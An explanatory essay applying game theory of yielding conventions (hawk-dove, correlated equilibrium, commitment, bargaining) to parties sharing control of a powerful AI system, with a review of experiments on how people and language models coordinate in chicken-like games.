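# How distrustful parties agree on who yields when they share control of powerful AI

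## The game of who gives way

When two parties share control of a powerful AI system, they need a way to settle who has the last word. Suppose two states, A and B, have built a system together, and either can halt it. A wants the system to continue a military research programme, B wants the computing power for something else, and each government regards the decision as its own. If one state gives way, the other gets its decision. If neither does, both halt the system, the partnership collapses, and each faces a rival that holds half the secrets of a dangerous machine. Both states would rather give way than have that happen.

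A yielding convention is a rule that the parties settle in advance to decide, by role or by signal, which of them gives way in a clash. Each party prefers to follow it if the others do. Examples are "the state that hosts the data centre decides" and "we toss a coin". The alternative is coercion, in which whoever can threaten or impose the greater harm gets its way. The parties may be states, two companies with a joint contract, a developer and its government, or a group of people and an AI system whose judgement differs from theirs. The theory is much older than these cases and grew out of work on nuclear strategy and on fights between animals.

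Game theorists call this situation chicken, or the hawk-dove game. Each of two parties wants the other to yield, and both lose most if neither does. The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) set out a version with simple payoffs in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Let V be the value of the prize, here the final decision, and C the cost of a clash to whoever loses it.

| | B insists | B yields |
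|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | (V−C)/2 each | V to A, 0 to B |
| **A yields** | 0 to A, V to B | V/2 each |

If both insist, each is equally likely to win V or lose C, for an average payoff of (V−C)/2. If both yield, they split the prize or draw lots for it. For example, if V = 4 and C = 10, each party loses 3 on average when both insist. When only one insists, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. When both yield, each gets 2 on average.

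### What a rule is worth

Suppose A and B have no rule and nothing to tell them apart. Neither can safely insist every time, since the other might do the same, and neither wants to yield every time. So each chooses at random. If B insists with probability p, then A expects 4(1−p) − 3p from insisting and 2(1−p) from yielding. The two are equal when p = 0.4. If B insists more often than that, A does better to yield, and if B insists less often, A does better to insist. So 0.4, which is V/C, is the only probability at which neither side has a reason to change.

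Maynard Smith and Parker showed that this mixture is also an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that if a whole population adopts it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better. But the results are still poor, because both parties insist, and clash, in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of disputes, and each earns 1.2 on average.

Under a rule based on roles, whoever holds the favoured role insists and the other yields, so they never clash. If the roles fall to each party equally often, each earns 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2. A clash would destroy 10 points between them, or 5 each on average, and the rule removes a 16% risk of one, which accounts for the extra 0.8 that each party earns.

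### How much distrust the rule survives

This doesn't require much trust between the parties. If A holds the favoured role but thinks there is a probability q that B won't yield, A's expected payoff is 4(1−q) − 3q from insisting and 2(1−q) from giving way. A therefore does better to insist as long as q is below 40%.

B is supposed to yield but may suspect that A will back down. If B thinks the probability of that is r, yielding brings it 2r and insisting brings it 4r − 3(1−r). Yielding is better for B as long as r is below 60%. Both parties would still follow the rule even if each expected the other to break it one time in three.

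In general, the favoured party insists as long as it thinks the chance of resistance is below V/C, and the other party yields as long as it thinks the chance that its opponent will fold is below 1 − V/C. As V grows relative to C, the first limit rises and the second falls, so the party with the worse role needs less doubt to abandon it. With V = 9 and C = 10, the favoured party insists until it sees more than a 90% chance of resistance, while the yielding party stops yielding once it sees more than a 10% chance that its opponent will fold.

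The rule fails once V exceeds C. Suppose V is 12 and C is 10. If the opponent insists, a side gets 1 by insisting and 0 by yielding. If the opponent yields, it gets 12 by insisting and 6 by yielding. Insisting is better whatever the opponent does, so no rule for yielding can hold in a single encounter. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides insist and get 1 each, although they would each get 6 if both yielded.

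The outcome depends on the parties' own estimates of V and C. A government that believed control of the most advanced AI would settle the balance of power for good, and that it would lose only some data centres in a clash, would have no reason to follow any rule that required it to yield. Persuading it to yield would mean changing one of those beliefs or the facts behind them.

### Roles that settle the matter

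The role in such a rule can be almost anything. Maynard Smith and Parker used the example of a "discoverer" and a "latecomer" who meet over the same resource. Arriving first does not make an animal stronger or the resource worth more to it, but each animal can still use the order of arrival to decide what to do. This is a role asymmetry, a difference between the parties that leaves the payoffs unchanged but can settle who yields. (Biologists call this an "uncorrelated asymmetry".) Maynard Smith and Parker admitted that they could give no pure example, since any real difference is likely to have some effect on strength or stakes. They claimed that a difference could settle a dispute even if it had no such effect.

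The opposite rule, under which the latecomer insists and the discoverer yields, is just as stable, because swapping the roles leaves every payoff unchanged. A discoverer who expects the latecomer to insist gets 0 by yielding and −3 by insisting, so it yields. Biologists know of a spider that follows this rule, leaving its hiding place when an intruder arrives. Which rule a population ends up with depends on its history. Many rules would work for A and B, but each party would prefer a different one.

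The balance between the two rules changes when one party has more at stake than the other. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a contest of endurance in which the winner is whoever holds out longer and one side has more to gain. They called the rule that favours the party with more to gain "common-sense" and its opposite "paradoxical". Both rules can still be stable, but a population that begins by ignoring the difference can move to the common-sense rule and not to the paradoxical one.

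Both parties must also read a role in the same way. If each judges for itself which of them is larger, both may conclude that they are, and then both insist. Maynard Smith and Parker found that fights become more frequent when the parties cannot judge the cue reliably. A cue that both can see clearly works well even when it is a bad predictor of who would win. They also found that bluffing spreads where nobody can tell it from real strength. "Whichever state has the more capable AI decides" would therefore be a bad rule, because the answer would be uncertain and each side would have a motive to exaggerate. The date of a signature would be a much better cue because both sides can see it clearly.

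The earlier calculation assumed that each individual is in each role equally often. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, asked what happens when the same individuals always have to yield. In the basic game they should keep yielding, since 0 is better than −3. Grafen argued that V and C change for these individuals. In a species where only owners breed and vacant territories are rare, an animal without a territory has almost no future to lose, so it loses almost nothing if it is beaten in a fight, even if it dies. The territory is also worth more, because in a population that respects ownership the winner keeps it. V rises, C falls towards zero, and the stability condition V < C fails. Grafen called such a difference "divisive" and the result the "desperado effect".

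Deferring to age avoids the problem because the young will be old themselves one day. Short-lived prizes avoid it too, because another will turn up soon. An example is the patches of sunlight that male speckled wood butterflies occupy on a woodland floor. Grafen concluded that a rule of this kind can settle only fights whose outcome does not matter greatly to the animals.

This is a problem for shared control of AI, because the final say over a powerful system looks more like a long-term territory than a patch of sunlight. Under a rule that always gives it to the same party, the other must accept permanent exclusion from something that may keep growing in value, and the more complete the exclusion, the less the excluded party has to lose by fighting. The effect should be weaker here, since Grafen was writing about reproduction and a state or company has many other interests. But it still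 gives anyone designing such a rule a reason to have the parties take turns yielding.

### Signals that both sides follow

A and B can also use a signal to decide who yields, and the standard example is a traffic light. The university lecture notes *NETS 412* (Roth, 2017) give two drivers a payoff of 1 for going while the other stops, 0 for stopping, and −100 each if both go. Without a light, the only stable arrangement that treats the drivers alike has each of them stopping with probability 100/101. Each then earns 0 on average and still runs a small risk of a crash. A light that shows green to one driver at random and red to the other raises each driver's average to one half and removes the risk of a crash. No one has to enforce the signal, because a driver who sees red knows that the other sees green and is better off stopping.

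The economist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium each party follows a shared signal because, given that the others follow it, departing does not pay. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a fifty-year retrospect on Aumann's article, state the condition exactly. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions with known probabilities p and privately recommends to each player its own part. For every player, every recommended action a and every alternative b, it must hold that

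Σ p(a, s) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(a, s) · u(b, s),

where s runs over everything the other players might do and u is the player's payoff. In words: having heard its recommendation, and having worked out what the others have probably heard, no player expects to gain by doing something else.

Private recommendations can do better than a public light. In one of Aumann's examples, simplified here by omitting an action that doesn't affect the result, two players get 6 each if both hold back. If only one does, the bold player gets 7 and the other 2, and if neither does, both get 0. A mediator picks one of the three combinations without a clash, each with probability one third, and privately tells each player what to do. A player told to hold back knows that the other is equally likely to be holding back or not. Obeying brings an average of (6+2)/2 = 4 and disobeying (7+0)/2 = 3.5, so the player obeys.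 Each player earns 5 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the best equilibrium without a mediator. Private recommendations gain nothing in the hawk-dove game with V = 4, because every outcome without a clash divides the same total of 4 and a public coin already avoids every clash.

A signal requires some agreement about its odds. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) shows, in Forges and Ray's summary, that correlated equilibria are the outcomes open to players who start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff. Distrustful parties may not start from the same probabilities. If A suspects that B has weighted the coin or bribed the mediator, they no longer agree on what the signal means, and A may refuse to follow it. Much of the practical work in any signal-based rule is therefore providing a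 coin that both sides can inspect.

### Focal points and self-binding

Parties sometimes find a rule without negotiating one. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. The only advantage of these choices is that each person expects the other to think of them. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Equal shares, the status quo and "first come, first served" are also focal points, and they can help parties settle on one yielding rule out of the many that would be stable. Focal points help less when each party has a favourite. For example, if one state hosts the data centre and another paid for the chips, the first will find it natural to decide by location and the second by financial contribution.

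Schelling's other main theme was commitment. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, identifies commitment as the subject of the second chapter of Schelling's 1960 book and coordination as the subject of the third. The commitment chapter was first published as an article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which covers both tacit and explicit bargaining. Schelling later quoted the article's central idea in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

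A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the party that made it worse off than keeping it. The usual illustration is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. In the numbers used here, once A cannot yield, B gets 0 by yielding and −3 by insisting, so B yields and A gets 4. Now suppose that A can still yield but announces that it will insist, and would suffer a penalty k (a lost election, say) for backing down. If B also insists, A loses 3 by standing firm and k by backing down, so the announcement is credible if k is more than 3, or in general more than (C−V)/2. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) builds a model of bargaining on this idea, in which the power to commit comes from what a party would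 lose by conceding.

Self-binding also makes promises more believable. A state can strengthen its promise to yield by putting its half of the system under a lock that only an arbitrator can open. But self-binding is dangerous as a threat when both parties think of it. If A and B throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, each gets −3, and both have a reason to hurry because whoever binds itself first gains the advantage.

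### Bargaining over the rule

Parties that can talk will usually bargain over which rule to adopt. What each gets if the negotiation fails is the disagreement point, and it shapes what each can expect from success. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that is still the standard one. Among the possible agreements, choose the one that maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u_A and u_B are the parties' payoffs from the agreement and d_A and d_B are their payoffs from disagreement. Nash derived the formula from a short list of conditions. One is that the result be Pareto-optimal, so that no change could help one party without hurting the other. Another is that parties in identical positions receive identical shares.

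Suppose that A and B are bargaining over how to share an average payoff of 4 by adjusting how often each gets the final decision. If failure means going back to having no rule, which is worth 1.2 to each, the formula gives them 2 each. Now suppose that failure means a certain clash, which would give A −1 and B −3. The product (u_A + 1)(u_B + 3) is largest when A gets 3 and B gets 1, so A gets the final decision in three disputes out of four. A gains because failure would hurt B more, even though A has not used force and its case on the merits is no stronger.

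Bargaining can fail even when an available agreement would leave both sides better off than disagreement. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation of why this happens in wars, and his three reasons apply to many other disputes.

One reason is private information. Suppose that B could get 2.5 without an agreement if it is strong and 0 if it is weak, and that only B knows which. A, which would get nothing without a deal, makes a single offer out of the 4. B will accept 2.5 whether it is strong or weak, which leaves A with 1.5. An offer of almost nothing leaves A with almost 4 if B is weak, but fails if B is strong. If A thinks the chance that B is weak is above 37.5%, the low offer gives A more on average. A strong B will then refuse it, even though both sides wanted a deal. Announcing that it is strong doesn't help B, because a weak B would announce the same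 thing. Such an announcement is cheap talk, a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and that binds nobody.

The commitment problem is that a bargain both sides would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. It arises even when both sides know everything. If B yields today in return for A's promise to yield next year, then by next year A will already have its benefit and B will have nothing left to withhold. B expects this, so it refuses today. A common cause is a power shift, a change in relative strength that alters what each side could win by refusing.

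The last reason is that some prizes cannot be divided. Two states cannot both have the final decision on the same instruction, for example. Fearon thought this the least convincing of the three reasons, because parties can usually draw lots, take turns or compensate the loser, and a yielding convention is one way to do this. But taking turns and compensating the loser later both rely on promises, so an indivisible prize tends to bring back the commitment problem.

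Capable negotiators would not necessarily escape these difficulties. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even very intelligent AI systems could fail to reach agreement if their developers built them separately. One system might seek the largest total payoff and the other the most equal shares. Each might also be committed to refusing offers that fall below its own standard of fairness, to avoid inviting exploitation. They could try to bargain over which standard to use, but every standard favours someone, so they would face the same problem again. The article proposes that people settle the matter early, while they know too little about the consequences to tell which arrangement will favour them. Its models are presented as illustrations and do not show how likely such failures are. The argument for early agreement is still strong,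 and it applies even when AI systems are not doing the bargaining, since A and B will accept a coin toss more easily before the coin is tossed than after.

### When the parties meet again

A single encounter with V above C leaves no room for a rule. Repetition can make room. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe the textbook mechanism, a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other side cheats once, and never again after that. It works if the future matters enough. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a party gives to the next dispute relative to the present one. It is low for a party that is impatient or doubts that there will be a next dispute. Keeping the rule is worthwhile if

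gain from one breach ≤ δ/(1−δ) × loss in each later round.

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 a round while both cooperate. A player who cheats gets 4 once, but mutual distrust then leaves each player with 1 a round. Cheating therefore gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation can last only if δ, the weight players give the next round relative to the current one, is at least one third.

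The same calculation applies to a rule under which a coin decides each dispute and any breach ends the arrangement, after which both parties always insist. With V = 12 and C = 10 again, a party that loses the toss gains 1 by insisting anyway, but then earns 1 a round instead of an average of 6. The rule therefore holds if δ is at least 1/6. For any V above C, the threshold is 1 − C/V. With V = 100 and C = 10 it is 0.9, and few governments facing an election could promise to give the future that much weight. A rule under which B always yields is even less stable. B would earn 0 a round by keeping it and 1 a round by fighting, so B would break it whatever the value of δ, which puts B in the same position as Grafen's desperado.

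Conitzer and Oesterheld are cautious about repetition because it allows many equilibria, and the players still have to settle on one. In their simulations of players on a social network, a gradual change in conditions tipped everyone from cooperation to none at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that repetition can do damage even where V is below C and a rule would hold in a single game. A party may accept a few failures now in the hope of shifting the other to a rule it likes better.

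Some games happen only once. If winning a single dispute gave the winner lasting control of the AI system, the loser would have no later round in which to punish the winner, and δ would be zero. For one-off games with high stakes, Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a form of disarmament in which the players take turns removing some of their own options, and each continues only after verifying the other's last step. The steps must be ordered so that neither player has a reason to stop halfway, and such an order does not always exist.

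### Convention and coercion

A convention depends on fear of a clash, just as a threat does. B yields to the coin because insisting would bring it −3; if a clash did it no harm, B would ignore the coin. Parker and Rubenstein make the same point about animals in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. A rule that decides by role which animal yields, or the opposite rule, is stable only if breaking it would lead to a damaging enough fight, although animals that follow the rule normally never fight that way. So we cannot tell from the presence of fear whether agreement or coercion decided a dispute.

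Under a convention, who yields depends on a role or a signal, such as a coin toss, through a rule that both parties accepted before the dispute arose. Under coercion, the party that stands to suffer more yields. The two can be told apart by considering what would change the outcome. If the other party would yield had the coin landed the other way, with everything else the same, a convention is at work. If the outcome would be reversed had the coin landed the same way but the loser been somewhat better armed, coercion decided who yielded, and the coin did not.

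The difference in strength between the parties limits which conventions they can use. Suppose A would win a fight with probability x, with V = 4 and C = 10 as before. When the rule requires A to yield, A gets 0 by yielding and expects 4x − 10(1−x) from fighting. Fighting is better once x passes 10/14, or about 71%. Below that, even a rule that always favours the weaker party is stable, which is the "paradoxical" case Maynard Smith and Parker described for contests between unequal fighters. Above it, in a single encounter, A will not respect a coin toss either, and the only rule left is that A decides. Coercion would produce the same result, so agreeing to the rule beforehand makes very little difference.

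The bargaining example is harder to classify. There A obtained the last word in three disputes out of four because a clash would have hurt B more. If the two states implement this with a weighted lottery and both abide by the draw, convention decides each dispute, but the odds came from a threat. How the parties came to adopt a rule therefore matters as well as what decides a dispute once they have it. The answers can also change over time. If A loses a draw but threatens to shut down the whole system unless B gives way, and B does, then coercion has decided that dispute despite their agreement.

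## Experiments in which people and language models must take turns

Two parties may never think of a rule for yielding, even when it would benefit both a lot. Economists test this by paying volunteers to play games such as chicken and recording how often they clash. Researchers now run similar games with language models, which they can test by the thousand and which may one day do some of the bargaining themselves. Both kinds of experiment give evidence about whether players find a rule unaided and what helps when they don't.

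### People, with and without a mediator

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had volunteers play the game of chicken. In some sessions, a third party gave the players private recommendations, and the players knew the probabilities used to draw them. Without recommendations, players behaved much as the theory of random play predicts, insisting some of the time and accepting some clashes.

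Some of the mediator's recommendations formed a correlated equilibrium that paid the players well, and some formed one that paid worse than any equilibrium they could have reached without a mediator. Another set promised high payoffs but left each player with a reason to disobey. People followed the recommendations only if they could not gain by disobeying and would also do better than in the equilibria available without a mediator. Aumann's definition of a correlated equilibrium includes only the first condition, so in theory a bad one is as stable as a good one. A mediator between distrustful parties probably needs a rule that visibly benefits both of them and that neither can gain by breaking.

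*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) found that people in a hawk-dove game were reluctant to follow certain recommendations. They followed them when their opponents were computers that always followed theirs, even if another person collected the computer's earnings. So the reluctance came from uncertainty about what the opponent would do, not resentment at the opponent's gain.

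People can also take turns without a mediator if they meet repeatedly. In *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2013) studied pairs who had to settle again and again who got the better part of a shared resource. Each pair played for an indefinite number of rounds, then everyone moved to a partner they had not met before. Turn-taking was common whether the conflict of interest was mild or severe. Players who had taken turns successfully were more likely to do so again, and they often taught the practice to new partners. They taught more often when the conflict was mild, because they then gave up less by teaching and gained more from it.

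### GPT-4 and the battle of the sexes

The usual starting point for language models is *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025), which tested GPT-4 and several older or smaller models. One of the games was the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but have different favourites, so one must give up its favourite each time they match. Over many rounds, the obvious fair solution is to alternate.

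GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest and badly in this one. It tended to keep choosing its own preferred option, even when its partner alternated in a simple pattern. Mori and Johnson (2026) cite this failure in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* as an early sign that better reasoning does not guarantee better collective results. GPT-4 coordinated better, including with human players, when Akata and colleagues prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. It could evidently work out what its partner was doing, but it did not use that knowledge unless asked for a prediction.

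GPT-4 was released in 2023, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would play the same game. Later experiments have used newer models, but mostly in other games.

### Alternating in step

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested chicken under the name Snowdrift. Each player gets 3 if both yield. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither yields, both get 0. They also tested the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games with less conflict, Stag Hunt and Harmony. In Stag Hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not. In Harmony, cooperating is always the better choice.

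The players were four small open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each played ten rounds against a copy of itself without being told how long the game would last. The researchers described each game in six ways, including as a business rivalry, a friendship and a dispute between nations. For each combination of model, game and description, they ran 100 pairs with messages and 100 without, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

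Lorè and colleagues measured stability by how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. An agent that chooses one action with a fixed probability p, independently each round, switches with probability 2p(1−p), which is at most 50%. Without messages, the models switched 63.8% of the time on average, so many of them must have been alternating in some regular way. Qwen switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 91.7%.

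In Snowdrift, both agents alternated perfectly in 583 of the 600 Qwen pairs, but only 69 of those pairs took turns. The other 514 alternated in step, with both agents yielding in one round and both insisting in the next. Of the 526 Granite pairs that alternated perfectly, 107 took turns. Two agents who take turns get an average payoff of 3 a round, while two who alternate in step get 1.5. Qwen averaged 1.70, hardly better than the 1.67 that each player would get in the equilibrium where both insist at random.

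Reciprocity can't explain the pattern, because two agents that started with the same action and then copied each other's last move would never switch. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating their most recent answer, but testing this would require varying how the prompt displays earlier rounds, which they did not do.

They then let each agent send one short, non-binding sentence before every round. Average switching fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. It fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and rose in five, all of which described a friendship or a team. In Snowdrift it fell from 99.5% to 12.6% for Qwen and from 98.5% to 19.1% for Granite. It fell much less for Gemma (53.8% to 25.8%) and Falcon (42.5% to 30.3%).

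The outcomes in Snowdrift changed as follows, averaged over the four models:

| Outcome | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| One yields | 26.6% | 18.3% |
| Neither yields | 25.2% | 6.4% |

Clashes fell by about three quarters, and the average payoff rose from 2.25 to 2.81 a round. But the share of rounds in which exactly one model yielded also fell. The models had moved towards yielding together rather than towards a rule about who yields.

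Turn-taking is easier to sustain than joint yielding. Under turn-taking, the agent whose turn it is to yield gets 1 by doing so and 0 by insisting, so it has no reason to cheat. When both yield, either could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by insisting. If a single breach sent both back to insisting at random, they would keep yielding together only if each valued the next round at least 60% as much as the present one. Joint yielding also doesn't work when someone has to make a decision, such as whether a shared AI system runs tonight.

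The instructions may have pushed the models in this direction, because they told each agent not to disclose its action or strategy in its message. An agent that followed them could not propose "you take the odd rounds and I take the even ones". The experiment therefore shows that vague talk can steady these models, but not whether they would agree to take turns if they could discuss it.

Some of the steadying effect of messages came simply from the presence of text. Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from the games with messages, changing only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. A string of irrelevant facts, beginning with "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points. When the prompt attributed the same facts to the partner, switching rose by 8.2 points. For Granite, the latest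 message made almost no difference, although messages had cut its switching by 73.5 points in the full games. Its stability must have come mostly from earlier messages, its own messages or the history those messages produced.

The effect of a message also depended on the partner's record. In another replay, the partner had just cooperated or declined to, and then announced that it would pursue either mutual benefit or its own highest score. For Gemma, the selfish announcement raised expected switching by 11.9 points relative to the friendly one if the partner had just cooperated, and lowered it by 24.3 points if it had not. Agents may switch less when a partner's message matches its recent behavior. If so, a friendly declaration from a party with a hostile record could make the other party's behavior less predictable.

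In two of the models, the researchers also found a direction in the internal activity that separated friendly from selfish messages, and removed it whenever the agent chose an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At one late layer of Qwen, switching rose from 6% to 70%. This shows that the stable behaviour depended on something in that part of the network. The researchers did not remove a random direction for comparison, so the result does not show that this direction mattered more than any other.

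### Signals without agreed meanings

Agents can signal to each other with numbers as well as words. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same Snowdrift payoffs and let them exchange either ordinary sentences or strings of ten numbers with no assigned meaning. For comparison, some agents produced numbers without being told to communicate, and others saw random numbers from a computer program. GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 played the same four games as in Lorè and colleagues' study, for a total of 26,880 plays. Each prompt also described its agent as either cooperative or selfish, and neither agent knew how the other was described.

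In single games of Snowdrift, communication had no discernible effect on GPT-4o, and the assigned personality mostly determined the outcome. Mistral Large followed its personality almost mechanically, so a cooperative agent yielded to a selfish one and the pair avoided a clash. Neither agent was responding to the other's role, so this only resembles a role-based rule. When two selfish Mistral agents played repeated Snowdrift, both insisted in the final round every time, whatever messages they had exchanged, whereas under a working convention one of them would have yielded.

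Agents sometimes clashed more often when they talked. In repeated Snowdrift between a cooperative and a selfish Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents yielded in only 8% of final-round choices when their messages were sentences or decimal numbers, so neither agent yielded in more than four pairs in five. With random numbers from an outside source instead, they yielded in 33% of final-round choices.

Some exchanges closely resembled signals about who should yield. In 18 of 50 single Snowdrift games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o, the cooperative agent sent ten 3s and yielded, and the selfish agent answered with ten 5s and insisted. In this game, a player earns 3 if both yield and 5 for insisting while the other yields. But the numbers had no fixed meaning. In Stag Hunt, the most common exchange was a row of 4s answered by a row of 3s, and the cooperative agent cooperated after it nine times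 out of 18.

The agents sometimes responded to the numbers. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's action was statistically related to the message it had just received. In single games, they found a significant relation in 21 of 60 testable combinations when agents were told to communicate, in 23 of 57 when the model produced numbers without being told to communicate, and in none of 53 when the outside program supplied the numbers. This is not enough for a correlated equilibrium, because nothing in these exchanges established which action a signal recommended.

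The repeated games were also poorly suited to testing for turn-taking. The agents knew there would be ten rounds, and according to the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt that Buscemi and colleagues print, only the final round's penalty would apply. The other games share the same template. If the Snowdrift prompt included the equivalent line, an agent gained nothing by yielding in one round in exchange for getting its way in another, unless its own turn came last.

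### When players only need to match

Choosing a rule is easier if nobody minds which rule wins. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) studied this simpler problem with groups of 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each round, two connected agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. No agent had a favourite letter, so their interests were fully aligned.

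Each agent could interact with only three neighbours and remembered its last two, five or ten interactions. The researchers ran 432 simulations on eight networks. Some networks, which they call decentralized, mixed the whole group well. Others, which they call centralized, consisted of tight clusters with few links between them.

Pairs nearly always learned to match. In well-mixed networks, agents with a memory of two interactions matched 99.6% of the time by the end. With a memory of ten, they matched 85.2% of the time, apparently because they kept relying on outdated experience. Clustered networks matched 89% to 94% of the time regardless of memory length, but more letters remained in use because different clusters settled on different ones. With long memories, clustered groups settled in about 190 rounds, compared with 615 for well-mixed groups. Agents on the bridges between clusters had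 the lowest success because their neighbours favoured different letters.

A similar split would do more damage in a game of yielding. If players from two clusters with different rules met, each might expect the other to yield, and both would refuse to. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test this, and their results give no reason to think that players with opposed interests would converge as readily as theirs did. The results do show that success between neighbours is weak evidence that everyone shares the same rule.

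### Several agents and a limited resource

Mori and Johnson studied a problem closer to sharing computing power. In each round, agents in groups of three or four decided whether to request one unit of a resource. Each agent wanted access, but the resource could serve only one or two of them at a time, so their interests conflicted. Too many requests overloaded the system. The agents could not communicate, but they saw how many had made requests in recent rounds.

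When four agents shared a system with room for two, groups of larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to make a request, three or more would have done so, overloading the system, in only 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike from the same history and so make their requests at the same time, which would be the in-step problem with more players.

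The comparison between large and small models is weak, as the authors acknowledge, because other features of the runs also varied. It is also hard to reconcile with another of their figures. They place 19 of the 20 agents from their large-model, four-agent experiments in a group whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. Each overload needed three of the four agents, so if these were the runs with the 72.5% overload rate, the 20 agents must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average.

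Personality prompts mattered more. With three agents and room for one, groups of agents described as cautious overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, and groups described as optimistic did so in 89%. The scoring gave these agents little reason to take turns. An agent scored 1 if it requested when there was room or held back when the system was overloaded, and −1 otherwise. The three agents therefore scored −1 in total whether one request succeeded or two clashed. With four agents and room for two, coordination did raise the total score, which was 0 with two requests and −2 with three.

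Some agents ended up yielding almost permanently. Mori and Johnson classified about a quarter of the 154 agents as conservative. These agents made requests in 20% of rounds, and their longest spells without access averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them got no access in 100 rounds. A system like this can look calm while it repeatedly excludes the same party. Grafen thought this kind of division would eventually provoke a fight, but the agents in the experiment had no way to start one.

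### What the prompt supplies

Language model agents that seem to discover cooperation may be responding to their instructions. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents built on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In a two-player version, each agent bids 0.5 in equilibrium and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, the shares stay the same and each earns 0.9. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round alone settled at the equilibrium, while agents with a different prompt lowered their bids and approached the best joint result.

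In that second prompt, Yao and colleagues told the agents that both sides would gain from lower bids, and advised them to signal with a low bid, match a partner who did the same and punish one who did not. The agents needed some skill to carry out this strategy, but the convention was already in the prompt. The result is encouraging for parties that can write a rule into their agents beforehand, but it provides little evidence about whether agents would find one on their own.

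An agent may also appear to cooperate with its partners while ignoring them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Six players each started with 40 units and could contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a catastrophe might destroy whatever they had kept. All the players benefited from avoiding the catastrophe, but each could keep more if the others contributed enough to prevent it.

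Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. In most models, these zero-risk payments fell when Huynh and colleagues wrote in the prompt that only the agent's own payoff mattered. They then placed single models among scripted partners. In some groups the partners paid enough to reach the group's target without the model, and in others they paid nothing, so the group could not reach it. In both cases the model would have earned the most by keeping all its money, but no model did so.

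Six copies of such a model playing together would look like a group keeping its agreement. A yielding convention needs agents that give way in one role and insist in the other, so tests should put each agent in both roles and vary its partners. In groups where Huynh and colleagues mixed two models, one agent that stopped paying in the last round was often enough to make the group fail if the other members paid exactly their share.

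In almost all the other experiments, a model played with copies of itself. Copies have the same training and habits, which can help them coordinate or, as with Qwen, make them collide. Rival states would probably use different systems with different instructions, and neither side could assume that the other's system reasons like its own. We therefore can't infer how two such systems would behave from results between copies, whether good or bad.

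### Stakes, selection and power

The stakes in these games are small, since volunteers risk only part of their pay and language models lose only points they can't use elsewhere. The games also fix the losses from a clash and show them to everyone, which removes the disagreement about stakes that might lead a government to fight. A player's willingness to follow a mediator when a few dollars are at stake is therefore little evidence of what a state would do if it believed that yielding would leave a rival in permanent control.

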